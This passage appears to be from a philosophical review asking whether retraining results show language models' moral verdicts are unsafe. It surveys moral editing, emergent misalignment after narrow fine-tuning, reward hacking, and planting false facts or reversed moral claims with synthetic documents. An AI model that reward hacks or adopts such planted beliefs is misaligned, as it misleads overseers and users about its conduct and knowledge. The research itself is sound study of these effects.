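Ripa and Davies (2026), in *CounterMoral*, tried to change individual moral judgments in GPT2-XL, a small model from 2019. They wrote more than 1,200 edits under four ethical theories: deontology, utilitarianism, virtue ethics (about character) and care ethics (about relationships and other people's needs). Each edit is meant to change how the model completes a sentence. One, for example, should make it say that cheating on an exam illustrates "creativity" instead of "dishonesty".

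Researchers compared five techniques. One fine-tunes a single layer of the network. LoRA trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. ROME calculates a change to the weights that seem to store the association. SERAC and IKE do not change the model's weights. SERAC sends relevant prompts to a second model, and IKE puts examples of the new judgment into the prompt.

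The scores below are for 300 specific actions under each theory. A score of 1 means that the model always gave the new judgment.

| Technique | Original wording | Action reworded | Verb reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| SERAC | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| IKE | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

ROME's results show why the original wording is a poor test of an edit. Almost every edit succeeded with that wording, but only about a quarter of the new judgments carried over when the prompt described the same action in other words. ROME seems to have attached the new judgment to a phrase rather than the act. In a smaller test on broader actions, it did better with the larger model Llama-2-7b (0.47 against 0.30). Judgments about neighboring cases hardly changed under any technique, though Ripa and Davies consider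 their test of this limited.

The edits are a bigger problem for a debunker because most replace one description with another, and both may be true. Cheating can be both dishonest and creative. Funding wildlife conservation can protect biodiversity, as in the original judgment, and also tourism, as in the new one. Few edits reverse right and wrong. The original model also favored many of the conventional judgments only weakly. Under care ethics and virtue ethics, it gave the conventional description and the new one nearly the same probability.

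An edit that made the model approve of torture would show that its original verdict was unsafe only if someone could easily have made that edit. The same is true of planted documents.

### Bad conduct from narrow training

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers containing insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. The rate of harmful answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley's group had picked out afterwards, but 6% on 48 questions they had registered in advance, according to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026). *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the effect largely disappeared when the training material presented the same code as part of a security course. The code alone therefore can't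 explain the change. The model may have learned from what the code seemed to imply about the assistant who wrote it.

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff also measured moral opinions in one follow-up, *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026). They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 insecure coding answers. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, using the worst of ten responses to each of 320 provocative prompts. They also gave the models a questionnaire designed for people, with 36 statements about care, equality, loyalty and other moral concerns. Questionnaire scores range from −0.5, for full agreement with the original model's moral leaning, to +0.5, for the opposite leaning.

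| Model | Harmfulness | Moral questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.07 | −0.17 |
| After wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | +0.09 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | −0.29 |

Training on wrong trivia answers, which have no obvious moral content, made the models behave much worse and moved their stated moral opinions toward the opposite side. Retraining on correct answers reduced harmfulness again, but only to 0.43. Training on insecure code also made the models behave worse, but their average answers on the questionnaire moved slightly further toward the original side. Vaugrante and colleagues warn that the code results are inconsistent and that some of the questionnaire's statements are ambiguous. Even so, measuring a change in a model's conduct can't replace asking for its moral verdict.

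Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found a similar split in Qwen 2.5 32B. After training on bad legal advice, the model gave at least one harmful response in ten attempts for 92% of the prompts. Yet when it had to choose which of two AI descriptions fitted it better, it chose the well-behaved AI every time. After training on risky financial advice, it almost always chose the badly behaved one.

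Emergent misalignment is far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein compared copies of 12 open models trained on insecure code with copies trained on secure code, using two random seeds for each. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, and three others did so with one. The effect usually appeared late in training, and in five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about writing insecure code.

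Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight open models on 13 sets of fine-tuning data, with one seed each. They measured eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception and discrimination, and left out questions from the subject area of the training data. If r is the rate of a behavior before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, the shift is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

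A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, gives a shift of 0.5. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to size. The most affected model also lost some general ability, which may have inflated its score. The least affected model has an unusual design that let the fine-tuning reach only part of the network, which may explain its stability.

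Domingues and colleagues also compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical misalignment rates on the original eight questions. In 68% of these pairs, the two models' shifts in at least one behavior differed by more than 0.20. A model's misalignment rate is therefore weak evidence of which behaviors changed, and presumably even weaker evidence of which moral verdicts changed.

### Reversed labels and missing words

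No published study seems to have trained a model on reversed moral labels or on text without moral vocabulary. The label experiment would be cheap. A researcher could take everyday situations that people have labeled "wrong" or "acceptable", swap the labels and fine-tune a model on the result. It would be better to swap the labels for only one kind of act, such as lying, and then ask the model about theft as well. If the researcher swaps every label, the model may just learn to write "wrong" where it used to write "acceptable".

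Removing moral vocabulary is harder. The filters in the pretraining experiments removed documents about AI or harmful documents, but left ordinary moral language in place. Even if someone deleted every "wrong", "cruel" and "deserve", the corpus would still describe apologies, punishments and people who lost their friends after betraying them. The experimenter would also have to ask for a verdict without using those words, for instance by asking whether a person's neighbors would expect an apology. If the model still separated cruelty from kindness much as usual, its verdicts would not depend on explicit moral statements, but they might still depend on descriptions of how people react to cruelty, and those reactions reflect people's moral beliefs.

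### Which of these changes are close?

The last column of this table assumes that the change counts as close and that the questions have right answers.

| Study | Change | Effect | What it would imply for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | Generated stories, 1% of tokens | Misaligned choices go from 45% to 9% or 51% | Predictions about AI conduct are unsafe; moral verdicts are untested |
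| Minder and colleagues | Moral comments, 0.55% of tokens | Different values come first | Some priorities between values are unsafe |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | About 3,000 documents | 77% on animal welfare, but the advantage fades | Concern for animals is unsafe, perhaps only as a derivative judgment |
| Ripa and Davies | One judgment per edit | Up to 100% success on the original wording | Descriptions of acts are unsafe; few edits test right and wrong |
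| Vaugrante and colleagues | 800 wrong trivia answers | Harmfulness rises from 0.07 to 0.71, and moral opinions shift | Some moral opinions are unsafe even when no moral text changes |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | 5,400 insecure coding answers | 2 of 12 open models consistently affected | Good conduct is unsafe in some large models; verdicts are untested |

The amount of text changed is also a poor guide to the effect on a model. Fine-tuning on 800 trivia answers changed GPT-4.1's conduct more than billions of tokens of bad examples changed the choices of Tice's models, though the tests were different. A small amount of fine-tuning text may have unusual influence because fine-tuning comes last in training.

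The changes also differ in how easily they could have happened. A fine-tuning dataset is much more likely to contain some wrong answers by accident than to consist entirely of them. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's moral alignment hardly changed when 10 to 25% of the fine-tuning answers were incorrect. In finance, health and law, noticeable effects appeared only when more than 75% were incorrect, and in coding the mix of correct and incorrect answers made no difference. These results suggest that a model's good conduct is fairly stable against ordinary carelessness in its training data.

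The moral comments, by contrast, could easily have been different, since developers already write principles for their models and another team could have written other ones. If a finished model puts truthfulness above care because its developers' list did, a debunker can reasonably treat models trained on other lists as ones that could easily have been built instead. The realist would have to reply that the developers had good reasons for their list and would not easily have chosen a worse one, which is a claim about the developers' moral beliefs rather than about the model.

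## What do altered corpora do to beliefs whose truth is already known?

Training on altered text can change a model's answers even about settled facts. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, trained models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on texts about 52 such facts. Some of the texts replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one, such as Marseille instead of Paris as the capital of France. When 10% of the texts were false, the models gave the wrong answer 5 to 9% of the time. When half were false, they gave it 27 to 33% of the time, and at 90% or more the figure was over 55%. Now suppose a model is given further training on moral texts, half of which reverse the usual verdict, and then gives the reversed verdict about 30% of the time. A debunker might conclude that moral verdicts just follow the text, but answers about settled facts changed by about the same amount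 when half the texts were false.

A flip rate for moral verdicts therefore means little without a control that makes the same change to questions with settled answers. Controls can also show whether training on contradictory text favors true answers at all. If it doesn't even in arithmetic, we shouldn't expect it to in ethics. The models that Churina and colleagues used had already learned the right answers in pretraining, so this test needs models trained from scratch.

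### Right and wrong answers in equal numbers

Krestnikov (2026) ran such a test in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. A program wrote step-by-step solutions to 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice in the corpus, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one in the same format.

In one version of the corpus the errors were random. For example, 3(2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15, but a wrong solution might contain an error in the last step and give 2x + 11. In another version the errors were *coherent*, meaning that the program applied one false rule to every problem of a given type. For multiplying out brackets, the false rule was a(b + c) = ab + c, which gives 2x + 5 for the same problem.

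Krestnikov then listed every wrong solution the program could have written for each problem, and measured how much of the probability the correct solution received:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ))

Half of the solutions in the corpus were correct, so a model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. A higher score means training favored the correct solution.

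| Weights | Share, random errors | Pair accuracy, random errors | Share, coherent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

At 86 million weights, the correct solutions had a modest advantage over random errors. A second corpus, from a different generator, gave almost the same result (59.4%). The correct solutions had no advantage over the coherent false rules at any size. The shares slightly below 50% don't mean that the models favored the false rules, because the false solutions were on average about half a character shorter, and shorter strings tend to be more probable. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the shares were between 46.7 and 49.3%.

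The very low shares in the first rows also need careful interpretation, because small models assign some probability to strings that never occurred in training. On a similar corpus with no wrong solutions, the correct solution's share was 99.7% in the largest of these models but only 64.1% in the smallest. A small preference for truth in the smaller models could therefore have gone unnoticed.

The third column shows pair accuracy, a more popular measure that makes the effect look much larger. It counts how often the correct solution is more probable, per character, than a single wrong one. Suppose a problem has 12 possible wrong answers, and a model has learned only that half of all solutions are correct. It gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer about 4%. The correct answer then wins every comparison with a single wrong one, although the model has no preference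 for truth. At 86 million weights, pair accuracy was 37.4 points above chance, while the share was only 9.0 points above. Whether a model appears to "prefer the truth" in contradictory data can therefore depend on which measure the researchers used.

Models also failed to reject coherent errors in ordinary prose. When Krestnikov altered Wikipedia paragraphs by consistently replacing one name with another, so that every "France" became "Japan", models preferred the original in only 46 to 49% of pairs. In mathematics, models readily preferred the more frequent rule. When 80% of the solutions followed the false rule, the smallest model preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs.

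### Predictable errors

The result seems to depend on whether a model can predict the error. In a further test, Krestnikov made wrong answers by adding a number from a fixed table to the correct product. In one version, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which entry to add, so a model could learn which wrong answer to expect. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights, the correct answer's share fell to between 43 and 45%, compared with 54 to 57% when the errors were random. When the choice of entry depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was just under 50%.

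This doesn't show that the models came to favor the false answers. At 474 million weights, the correct answer was still more probable than the wrong answer in the corpus, with 65.1% of their combined probability. The rest of the shortfall came from other wrong answers, and the models may just have been less confident about the arithmetic. Krestnikov's saved data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

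Coherent errors do not always survive. One false rule changed only the first multiplication in a solution and left the later steps correct. The correct solution received 55.6% of the probability split between it and the false one at 86 million weights, and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this. Models also favored correct solutions more often when the corpus included checks that linked the false results to other kinds of problems. Pair accuracy was 60 to 71% with the checks and about 50% without them, but Krestnikov did not measure the correct solutions' share of the probability in this case.

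The paper's title refers to an explanation that remains unproved. A correct rule is short, whereas random errors have to be memorized one by one, so a model that compresses its training text might favor the rule. If so, a false rule that takes more information to state should lose more probability. Krestnikov tested this with false rules that stored between 1 and 64 constants. In a model with 86 million weights, the correct answer's share did not rise with the number of constants; it went from 55.6% to 51.3%. An earlier version of the paper claimed support from a test with several competing false rules, but Krestnikov withdrew that claim because the apparent effect came from the pairwise measure.

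### A false but coherent moral code

Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment with moral verdicts. It would need a question with many possible answers, because if the only verdicts were "wrong" and "not wrong", random and coherent errors would look the same. A researcher could write thousands of short stories about an unpaid loan, each with ten named characters, and ask who ought to repay it. Every story would appear twice, once with the borrower as the answer and once with a false answer. The false answer would be either a character chosen at random or, under a coherent false code, always the lender's eldest child.

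If the results matched those in arithmetic, the model would assign the borrower somewhat more than half of the probability when the competing answers were random names, but no more than half when the competing answer was the eldest child. Training would then do nothing to remove an absurd moral code that was consistent and appeared as often as the ordinary one.

A debunker could use this result against the idea that training on text is a way of finding moral truth. But the same argument would apply to algebra, since training did not remove false algebra either. Whether ordinary training text is more reliable about ethics depends on the people who wrote it, and we can't learn about them from a corpus of invented loans.

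The borrower's advantage over random names would give a realist little support, because "the borrower repays" is a regular pattern and random names are not. The correct solutions in Krestnikov's corpora also always follow rules, so the experiments can't separate a preference for truth from a preference for regularity. A corpus with no correct solutions could separate them if each problem appeared once with a coherent error and once with a random one. If the coherent error received about 59% of the probability, regularity alone could explain the advantage of correct solutions. The moral version would compare the eldest child with random names.

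A better reply for the realist is that real moral codes are connected to other things people write about. A corpus from a society that made children repay the loans of their parents' debtors would also contain complaints, broken friendships and lenders who stopped lending. The result with linked checks gives some support to the idea that such connections help expose a false code. But they can also count against a true one. In the writing of a slaveholding society, for example, a pamphlet against slavery conflicts with laws, sermons, contracts and household advice.

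A model might also learn both codes and use whichever one fits the document. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, explain why this can help prediction. They trained very small models on pairs of statements. With probability ρ both statements were correct, and otherwise both were random. A model that recognizes from the first statement which kind of pair it has can predict the second one better. When there are very many possible answers, the gain approaches

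H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

which is largest when half of the pairs are correct. Real text has a weaker version of this pattern. In a collection of news articles, two events described in the same article were both certainly false about twice as often as chance would predict. An experimenter should therefore ask about the loan in a neutral setting, after a passage that follows the ordinary code, and after one that follows the false code. Three different answers would mean that the model had learned to recognize the codes without settling on either.

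### Implanting false facts

A researcher can also start from a finished model and try to change one belief. In synthetic document fine-tuning, the researcher trains the model further on generated documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's documents about compassion for animals worked in a similar way. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used the technique to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each fact, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true. Another model turned this description into 40,000 textbook passages, news articles and other documents. The researchers mixed these with the same number of ordinary web pages.

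They chose facts of four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | Example of an implanted falsehood |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
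| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

Slocum and colleagues then used three kinds of test to measure *belief depth*, the degree to which an implanted fact works like one learned in pretraining.

- *Generality.* Does the model use the fact in tasks that don't mention it? A model trained to accept that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
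- *Robustness.* Does the belief survive a challenge? The researchers told the model that it had been trained on something false, asked it to find errors in a text that stated the fact, and had another model argue against it over four turns.
- *Internal representation.* Does the network's activity look as it does for true statements? A *probe*, a simple classifier trained on that activity, tries to separate true statements from false ones.

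Most of the implanted facts did well on the behavioral tests, but the egregiously false ones were brittle. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, yet identified it as an error when asked to criticize a text that stated it. A stricter probe, trained on a smaller model with 20 false and 20 true implanted facts, picked out most of the falsehoods. It failed on all the events dated after the training data ended and on three of the five dated before.

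All 24 claims were false, so falsehood can't explain why models adopted some more readily than others. The probability that the original model gave to the false answer accounted for about 60% of the variation on most tests. Consistency between the documents also helped. Attributing the claims to famous institutions, invented ones or none at all made no clear difference. As in Krestnikov's experiments, models readily adopted consistent falsehoods, and they did so most readily where little of their earlier training contradicted them.

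### Implanting a reversed moral claim

Slocum and colleagues did not implant moral claims, and they list normative beliefs as future work. A researcher could use the same method to implant the claim that there is nothing wrong with breaking a promise to a dying friend, and compare it with false facts of each grade.

| Behavior of the reversed claim | What it would suggest | What it would leave open |
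|---|---|---|
| Like a plausible false fact, it survives challenges and affects related answers | Little else that the model has learned conflicts strongly with it | Whether it is true, since the implanted story about golf took hold and was false |
| Like an absurd false fact, it collapses when challenged and a probe can detect it | Much of what the model has learned conflicts with it | Whether it is false, since a true claim can conflict with most of a corpus |

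The first outcome would support a debunker's claim that the ordinary verdict is unsafe only if such documents could easily have been in the corpus. The same condition applies to planted documents. The second outcome would not show, as a realist might hope, that the implanted claim is false, because a true claim can also conflict with the rest of the corpus. Before 1931, for example, many geologists rejected the true claim that continents move. If that claim were implanted in a model trained only on text from before that year, it might prove brittle, and a probe might classify it as false. The same could happen to the claim that slavery is wrong in a model trained on the texts of a slaveholding society.

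Probe results need particular caution. In the small models that Ravfogel and colleagues trained, the "true" answer to a question was just the answer that appeared most often, and a simple probe could still separate true from false. A probe that classifies a moral claim as true may therefore be detecting that most of the corpus agrees with it. Slocum and colleagues found that their stricter probe responded partly to how normal a statement was, including how culturally conservative it was, so an unpopular moral truth would score poorly on it. They add that a model may represent a false fact differently for reasons unrelated to disbelief, for instance because generated documents use more words that express surprise.

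*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the closest published test of an evaluative claim, gives a further reason for caution. It studied reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in a task, for instance by ending a program before its tests can run. Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good conduct. The model then described reward hacking favorably, applied this view in related tasks and defended it in debates, so the implant had worked by the behavioral measures of belief depth.

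Next they rewarded the model for exploiting flawed programming tasks. It became more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. On a combined score where higher is worse, its four training runs ended between 0.37 and 0.55, while runs without the documents ended between 0.25 and 0.36. Learning to reward hack should not have led to other bad behavior if the model had really come to treat it as harmless. Telling the model in a prompt during training that reward hacking was acceptable largely prevented the misalignment.

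Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents changed the model's stated opinion without breaking the association between cheating and bad conduct that it had learned in pretraining. Creating a new association worked better. After training on documents in which reward hackers favored judging acts by their consequences, a model that learned to reward hack gave more reasons based on consequences. They tested only one model and one set of tasks, and more documents might have had a deeper effect. Still, a model that has learned to call cruelty admirable could pass every conversational test and keep most of its old associations with cruelty, so further training on a related task would be a useful addition to the three tests.

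### Choosing the control questions

A good control question should differ from the moral question only in having a settled answer. Since the original model's probabilities largely predict how easily a claim can be implanted, a researcher should first measure the probability of the reversed moral claim, then choose false facts with about the same probability. The documents for both should match in number, length, variety and consistency. If the moral claim is still much harder to implant, something other than these factors must explain the difference. It could be the fine-tuning that teaches chatbots to avoid endorsing harm, so the researcher should repeat the comparison on a model that has only been pretrained.

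The controls should include surprising truths as well as falsehoods. If true claims to which the original model assigns a low probability are as brittle as equally improbable false ones, then brittleness measures only conflict with earlier training, and the brittleness of a moral claim is no evidence that it is false. If the surprising truths hold up better, the method can detect truth to some extent in factual matters, but extending it to ethics would still require an argument. Truths may hold up better because they fit with many other facts in the corpus, and it is disputed whether moral truths are connected with other facts in the same way.

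Table manners depend on people's attitudes, but a corpus can still support them very consistently, so they would make another useful control. If reversed rules of etiquette are as hard to implant as reversed moral claims of similar probability, then that difficulty is not evidence of a truth beyond what people agree on.

The controls should go into a separate copy of the model from the moral claims, because training on false claims can affect moral behavior. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 27 billion weights on wrong answers to mathematics problems. As the answers became more wrong, the rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%. They also tested 12 false claims about recent events. For 11 of them, training the model to assert the claim on instruction caused more misalignment than training it on a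 coherent story in which the claim was true. The more strongly a model still represented the true version, the more misaligned it tended to be. An experimenter should therefore use coherent stories for both moral and factual claims, and train further copies on true versions of the same documents.

Results also depend on when in pretraining a model is tested. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested saved copies of models from many points in pretraining. They gave each copy examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, then asked about surprising ones, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. The models' ability to separate what is true from what sounds true rose and fell suddenly instead of improving steadily. In a related test with simple sums, one model's accuracy went from 81% to zero and back to 82% while it read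 about 40 billion tokens. An experimenter who tests only the final copy could mistake such a change for an effect of the altered corpus.

All these controls would require many training runs, but a single model could screen the claims first. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a model to treat any statement in a marked part of its prompt as something it already knew. After training on 10,000 facts, it acted on new false facts in 86% of its answers to simple questions, compared with 9% before. Egregious facts remained hard to implant, and the beliefs were less stable under challenge than those from separate fine-tuning. A researcher could use such a model to compare hundreds of reversed moral claims with factual controls in an afternoon. But because the model is trained to accept whatever that part of the prompt states, its easy acceptance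 of a moral claim would mean little. Only the claims it resisted would be worth testing with a full set of documents.

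## Has the model's moral concept changed, or only its verdicts?

If asked whether Eton is a public school, a model trained only on American text should answer no, because Eton charges fees. A model trained only on British text should answer yes, because "public school" is the traditional British name for a group of old fee-charging schools. Both answers are correct, since the phrase refers to a different kind of school in each set of texts.

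Retraining might change what a model's word "wrong" refers to. Suppose a retrained model answers that it is not wrong to mock a crying child. If its word "wrong" refers to the same property as the original model's, the two verdicts conflict and at least one is false. If the word now refers to something else, the new answer may be true. A belief is unsafe when its holder could easily have formed a false belief on the same question, so in this second case the change would not show that the original verdict was unsafe. An experimenter therefore needs a criterion for when two models share a moral concept, and philosophers disagree about what it should be.

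### Moral Twin Earth

The dispute goes back to a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is a different chemical, XYZ. People there call it "water", but intuitively their word refers to XYZ and ours to H₂O. A natural explanation is that a word refers to whatever causally regulates its use, which is XYZ there and H₂O here.

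The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed a similar theory for moral words. Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, reconstruct it as the claim that each moral term refers to the one natural property that causally regulates its use. They object with a thought experiment about Moral Twin Earth, whose inhabitants use "good" and "right" much as we do, to evaluate people and institutions and to decide what to do. In Väyrynen's version, from *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, Earthlings apply "good" to whatever maximizes overall happiness, and the Twins apply it to whatever they could will as a universal law.

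Different properties seem to regulate the two uses of "good". So on Boyd's theory, an Earthling who calls it good to kill one innocent person to save many does not contradict a Twin who denies it. Horgan and Timmons think the two clearly do disagree. They call a theory of meaning "chauvinistic" if it ties a word so closely to one group's usage that real disagreements count as misunderstandings. *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* raises a related problem about a single thinker, which is closer to the case of one model before and after fine-tuning.

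The intuition suggests a rival criterion, that two groups share a moral concept if their words play the same practical role in guiding choices, blame and resentment. In *Moral Functionalism*, Jackson and Pettit defend the broader view that moral terms get their meaning from their role in "folk morality", the whole of ordinary moral thinking. On that view, whether a retrained model still has the concept would depend on how much of folk morality its corpus preserved.

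The two criteria can give different results for a model trained on reversed norms, depending on how the researcher reverses them. One method swaps only the labels. Characters in the text still blame people who mock a crying child, and the mockers still apologize, but everyone calls the mockery "right". The other also reverses the practice, so characters blame people who comfort the child, call the comforting "wrong" and expect an apology.

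| Criterion | Swapped labels | Reversed practice |
|---|---|---|
| Same causal regulation | New concept, because kind acts now regulate "wrong" | New concept, for the same reason |
| Same practical role | New concept, because "wrong" now has the role of "right" | Same concept with opposite verdicts |

On either criterion, swapping the labels changes the word's meaning and provides no evidence about safety. A debunker who wants evidence from reversed norms needs a corpus with reversed practices and must also defend the practical-role criterion.

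On Boyd's theory, the retrained model's "wrong" may not even refer to kindness. For a word to refer to something, the theory requires causal mechanisms that tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that thing. Writers who see what cruelty does and correct one another could be part of such a mechanism, but a program that reverses every passage could not. Old books differ from the reversed text because people wrote them in response to real events. Boyd suggests that people who once defended slavery or the divine right of kings were talking about the same property as we are, and that biases distorted their views. If so, talkie-1930 and its modern twin probably share a moral concept, and at least one of them is mistaken where their verdicts conflict.

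Väyrynen uses this part of the theory to answer Horgan and Timmons. If further reasoning would lead Earthlings and Twins to the same moral views, the same property probably regulated both uses all along, so Boyd can accept that they disagree. If their views would still differ even without bias, something else must differ too, such as the role of the word, the truth of their initial beliefs or the reliability of their reasoning, and it is no longer clear that they mean the same thing.

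*The Revenge of Moral Twin Earth (2023)* rejects this last step. It considers the proposal that both communities refer to one higher-order property, such as satisfying human needs, which different moral codes can bring about. Two moral codes might meet human needs equally well, just as a diet of potatoes and corn and a diet of rice and fish can both meet nutritional needs. The communities could then be referring to the same property and still never agree, however well they reasoned.

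Some philosophers doubt that the Moral Twin Earth thought experiment shows much. Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, argues that intuitions about it do not constrain a theory of what moral words mean. *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) argues that the example is underdescribed and loses its intuitive force once someone fills in the details. The second objection is weaker for retrained models, because an experimenter can ask them as many further questions as they like.

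A change of concept might not satisfy a debunker either. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) imagines two communities that know everything about the properties their own moral words pick out. One concludes that it ought to kill one person to save five, and the other that it "ought-twin" not to, where "ought-twin" is its counterpart of "ought". Neither has a false belief, but nobody can both kill the person and refrain, so the question of what to do remains. Clarke-Doane considers knowledge of the twin property practically as bad as false moral belief. A debunker could therefore complain that we might easily have had a concept that would have led us to act differently, which may be a serious worry but is no longer one about safety.

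### Looking for the concept inside the network

Having a moral concept also requires a mechanism inside the network to support it. Several studies from 2026 looked for such mechanisms, but none compared models trained on different moral text.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* found five moral categories distinguishable in seven pretrained models. It represents each category as a direction in the network's activity. To find the direction for loyalty, for instance, the researchers averaged the activity produced by scenarios about loyalty and subtracted the average for other scenarios. They then checked whether Reddit posts that people had labeled as about loyalty lay further along this direction than comparison posts. A category counted as distinguishable if a labeled post lay further along its direction than a comparison post more than 55% of the time, which is a low bar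 because chance is 50%.

The directions also affect what the models answer. Adding one to the network's activity shifted answers to a moral questionnaire roughly in proportion to the amount added, in 68 of 70 combinations of model and category. (This test included the fine-tuned versions of the seven models.)

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) asked how such directions relate to one another. For each of six categories, including liberty, the study trained a probe on three OLMo models to separate 32 moral sentences from 32 neutral sentences on similar topics. The cosines between the six directions would be close to 1 if a model had only a general detector for moral content, and close to 0 if it represented the categories as unrelated.

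In the smallest model, the mean cosine between the moral categories was about 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees. Six non-moral concepts, such as tense, topic and sentiment, had a mean cosine of only 0.013 when probed in the same way. The moral categories are therefore distinct but have something in common. This pattern formed early in training, with the mean cosine rising from 0.06 before training to 0.34 after 5,000 steps, then falling slowly to 0.29 by step 36,000.

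It is less clear what the categories have in common. Moral sentences are often emotionally charged, so the common part could reflect emotion, and Reblitz-Richardson did not run the control that would rule this out. The non-moral concepts also did not include manners or prudence, so the common part could reflect the evaluation of conduct in general.

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* did compare morality with other norms. After using its original moral sentences to find the relevant parts of 14 models, it tested those parts on 227 new pairs of phrases, sorted by five human annotators:

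- 80 moral pairs, such as comforting or mocking a crying child;
- 107 pairs about prudence, etiquette, taste or evidence, such as greeting or avoiding the host at a party;
- 40 pairs about things rather than conduct, such as a good or a bad harvest.

The parts in question were attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. To measure a head's effect, the researchers ran the model on the worse phrase while copying in that head's output from the better phrase, and recorded how far the answer moved. They compared the ten heads that had seemed most moral in each model with all the others, using the ratio

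ρ = (share of the total effect on moral pairs) / (share on pairs about other norms)

A ratio well above 1 would mean that the heads specialize in morality. Across the 14 models, it was 1.00 when the prompt contained the word "morally" and 0.90 when it did not. The heads matter for moral answers, but they matter just as much for judgments about manners or careless reasoning. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, a standard set of moral test questions, removing them reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37 to 39%, compared with 1 to 3% for ten random heads.

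This complicates any claim to have found a moral concept. A researcher who had tested only moral examples would probably have concluded that these heads were specific to morality. If the same heads still produced a retrained model's verdicts, that would show only that the model still evaluates conduct, because after retraining it might use "wrong" to mean something closer to "rude".

Many apparently moral features were even less informative because they responded mainly to the word "morally" at the end of a prompt. A phrase about a harvest followed by "is morally" activated them 70 to 99% as strongly as a moral phrase did. Features like these could stay the same even if the model's moral concept changed completely, as long as the word "morally" was still used.

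The models nevertheless distinguish morality from other norms. Given a phrase followed by "is a matter of", they favored the annotators' category as the completion for 81 to 92% of the prompts. Interfering with the direction that carries this information weakened the preference for the better version of a moral pair in seven of eight smaller models, but only by 2 to 11%. Moral verdicts thus seem to depend mostly on a general capacity for evaluation and only slightly on the information that the matter is moral. Some psychologists hold a similar view of people, so this needn't mean that the models lack moral concepts.

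### Recovering moral labels without human answers

Another approach is to see whether a pretrained model already sorts acts in the way people do. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, gave four models moral claims without the human answers, such as the claim that it is polite to quit a job with no notice. An algorithm then searched for the set of true-or-false labels that best fit together according to the model. It looked for labels with a high value of

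Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labeled claims)

where xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ its proposed label, while penalizing contradictions. It started with a few random labels and mostly kept changes that improved the score.

In every model, the resulting labels matched the human ones on at least 81% of 2,024 everyday judgments. On the commonsense questions in ETHICS, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 65% when asked directly to 86%. On questions about which of two experiences was more pleasant, it improved only from 52% to 60%.

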